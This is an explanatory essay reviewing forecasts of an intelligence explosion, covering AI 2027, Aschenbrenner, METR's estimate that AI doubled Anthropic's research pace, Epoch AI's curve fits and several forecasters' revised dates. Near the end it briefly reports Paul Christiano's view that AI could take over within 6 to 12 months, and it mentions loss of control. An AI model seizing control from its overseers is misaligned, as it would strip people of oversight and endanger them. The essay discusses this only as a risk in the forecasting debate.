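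AI 2027's story has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, the date in the last row of the table, but its *Takeoff Forecast* centred on April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100. That range is so wide that almost nothing that happens in 2027 could prove the forecast wrong.

### Aschenbrenner's slower schedule and METR's estimate

In Aschenbrenner's slower schedule, AI makes work 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026/27 but still has blind spots outside engineering. This describes Anthropic well in the autumn of 2026, where METR found that work was roughly twice as fast.

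He was writing about the speed of work, though, and METR was measuring the speed of progress. He expected progress itself only to begin accelerating in that period. Research also needs compute, so by Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, researchers must get 2.6 times as much done for progress to be 1.7 times as fast. On that reading, Anthropic is ahead of his schedule.

But METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were a factor of 1.3 instead of 2. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic is also only one company, and METR found less acceleration when it counted every developer's models.

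The next step in his forecast, for 2027/28, is AI that automates more than 90% of research. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research in August 2026.

### Why a correct early step does not confirm the explosion

METR's finding is a problem for Naam's claim in September that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. It is much less of a problem for the view that AI will speed up coding and then stall on the rest of the job, which would also have led to faster progress in 2026.

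Suppose somebody gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance, and thinks a doubled pace by late 2026 is 60% likely if an explosion is coming and 30% likely if it isn't. After seeing the doubling, they should raise the 30% to about 46%, which still leaves the explosion less likely than not. If they thought the doubling equally likely either way, it should not change their estimate.

The later steps also require different abilities than the earlier ones. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over nearly everything that people still do, including deciding which ideas should get a large share of the company's chips. The agents in the shadow evaluations were weakest at this kind of judgement.

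The speed-up in AI progress arrived roughly on time, but better algorithms and reinforcement learning contributed more to it than AI 2027 or Aschenbrenner assumed. AI 2027 has a company training a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2025. Its authors later estimated that no company had trained anything much larger than GPT-4.5 that year, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a fortieth of the fictional model's compute. Aschenbrenner also expected the leading models to use far more compute by now. These results mildly support the general claim that AI keeps improving, but give less support to the calculations that produced the dates.

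### Whether public models show acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the record of AI progress, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. The test matters because a flexible curve can fit past data very well and still forecast badly.

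It used four measures: its own capability index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described them best. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast.

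A new training method would produce a switch from one straight line to a steeper one, while a feedback loop should keep bending the line upwards. But on any one measure, several bending curves fit nearly as well, so the data are also compatible with the beginning of a loop.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained for these conditions. Also, only about a year of data predates reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

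Results on time horizons are also mixed. Todd reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on it or slightly below at 80%. The model behind AI 2027 implied that the 80% horizon would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Reaching 120 hours by December would take almost seven doublings in eleven months, or one every seven weeks, while the 50% horizon had been doubling about every nineteen weeks. The prediction has probably failed, though METR's tasks are too short to measure a horizon of that length.

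Many people expect the horizon to grow ever faster, because a model that can plan and correct its own mistakes over two weeks should be able to do so over two months. One of Todd's readers had given up on this argument because a junior developer who reliably finishes two-week tasks is still nowhere near able to lead a project with a million lines of code.

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, began because two indexes gave different results. On Anthropic's index, the model looked like six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put it on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics counted for more at the top end of Epoch AI's. He thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run, and doubted that AI had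 helped researchers enough to explain it.

Anthropic's unreleased models have since kept up the faster pace, which suggests a lasting change at that company. But a lasting change could have causes other than AI doing research. A Redwood Research post had already predicted faster progress in 2026 than in 2025 because companies would train with much more compute and build better software around their models. METR's finding about Anthropic's training compute is evidence against the compute explanation. It is still unclear whether the change is lasting across the industry, because nobody has examined other companies' unreleased models in the same way.

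Todd also watches the price of compute. An AI that could do a remote worker's job would be worth roughly that worker's wage, perhaps $50 an hour. In the spring an Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten copies of a model like GPT-5. Rents had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. If they keep rising, AI labour is probably becoming more valuable. An AI company can inflate a benchmark score through its choice of training data, but it would find a rental price harder to inflate that way. A chip shortage would also raise rents, though.

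### How forecasters have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had, largely because it predicted that AI would help less before then. Kokotajlo now forecast "around 2030", and the group's revised date for superintelligence was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

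By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had relied on time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon would amount to an automated engineer, or whether any finite one would, so they also began using revenue and the speed-up that AI gives engineers.

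The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. By "superhuman AI researcher", they mean AI so good that a company would choose it, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

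Their biggest single reason was METR's report. They turned it and other evidence into dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
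| Extend the extra speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, since most of them extend recent trends at Anthropic. The last method deserves particular caution. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model's probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that reached that speed-up, which have the most explosive settings, and took their median. But when an outcome with a 4% probability in the model seems to happen, the model may have a flaw that no settings can fix, or the measurement may be too high. They looked for a flaw in the model and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold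 in May, the dates moved later.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but not its size. He puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He complains that forecasters should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying months earlier, and worries that some are now overreacting. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed. thezvi reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause.

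In November, Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast mainly because of how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

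Ege Erdil's forecast has changed much less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would leave AI better than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He co-wrote the 2024 estimates of the returns to research, which fell on either side of the threshold for an explosion.

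If an explosion would soon lead to full automation, Erdil's two numbers work out to about a 10% chance of an explosion each year until 2029 and roughly 4% a year after that. So he, like Aschenbrenner, thinks the wait could be long if an explosion does not happen soon, but they disagree about how likely it is to happen soon.

The forecasts are also hard to compare because they concern different events. Superhuman AI research could arrive years before AI that beats experts in every field, and automating all work, including physical work, could take longer still. A person could accept Lifland's date for the first and Erdil's for the last without contradiction. Forecasters mainly disagree about how fast the first would lead to the others. Patel expects a year or two of enormous progress after superhuman AI research arrives, while people who think limited compute or missing data will slow the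 automated researchers expect a longer gap.

### Whether the question matters

Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that people spend too much time asking whether an intelligence explosion is coming. If one is possible, he thinks it will happen, because no government could stop AI progress completely. Slowing progress by half would only move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He also doubts that safety research done beforehand could keep up with an AI that suddenly became far more intelligent.

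He also argues that steady progress is already startling and will make AI superhuman in most fields fairly soon, even without an explosion. He expects the economic effects to be uneven either way, because a technology typically does little for an industry until it is good enough to adopt, then raises productivity there very quickly.

Arvind Narayanan argues that society adapts slowly. In the talk published by AI as Normal Technology, he divides the spread of a technology into four stages: better methods, useful products, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around them. The fourth takes decades, and he thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering. He therefore advises people to build skills that complement AI instead of rushing to get rich before their skills lose their value. But he says his framework holds only "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement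 breaks the pattern, and that people should take that possibility seriously.

The best reply to both is that speed determines how much time people have to respond. thezvi writes that a plan is not good if it assumes more time than we may have, and that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. Smith's own example gives governments and researchers two to five extra years, which is a long time in AI policy. METR took eleven weeks to examine Anthropic. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as it used to, it would make about two years of progress at the old pace during a review that long.

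Slow adaptation protects jobs better than it protects against misuse or loss of control. An employer may need decades to reorganise a company around AI, but somebody who wants to use it to attack a power grid doesn't face that delay. Smith is right that a slowdown could not postpone an explosion for ever. The value of a few extra years depends on whether anybody can use them to make the resulting systems safer, and he is unusually pessimistic about that.
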